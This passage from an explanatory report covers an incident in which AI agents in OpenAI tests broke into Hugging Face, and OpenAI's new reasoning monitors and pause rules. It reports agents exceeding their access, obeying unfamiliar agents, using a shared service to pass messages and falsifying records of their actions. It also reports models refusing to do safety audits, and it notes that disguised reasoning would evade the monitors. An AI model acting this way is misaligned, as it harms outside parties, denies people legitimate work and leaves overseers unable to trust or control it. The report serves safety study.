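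Hugging Face chose that model because other providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Safeguards against misuse can evidently block other safety work too. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI removed them, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do Hall and Thompson's audits.

### What OpenAI changed

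OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably a generous assessment, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

An alert also helps only if people act on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the same shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

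OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will probably interrupt some harmless runs, but staff can no longer let a run continue because they are unsure whether the alarm is real.

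The company has also isolated its test systems more strictly and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. In training, it is making more use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for clarification. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The training changes address two direct causes of the incident, the impossible tasks and the models' readiness to obey unfamiliar agents.

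The new monitoring still relies on agents to reason openly. In July, agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, and METR isn't sure why. If later models start to disguise their reasoning too, the monitors will catch less.
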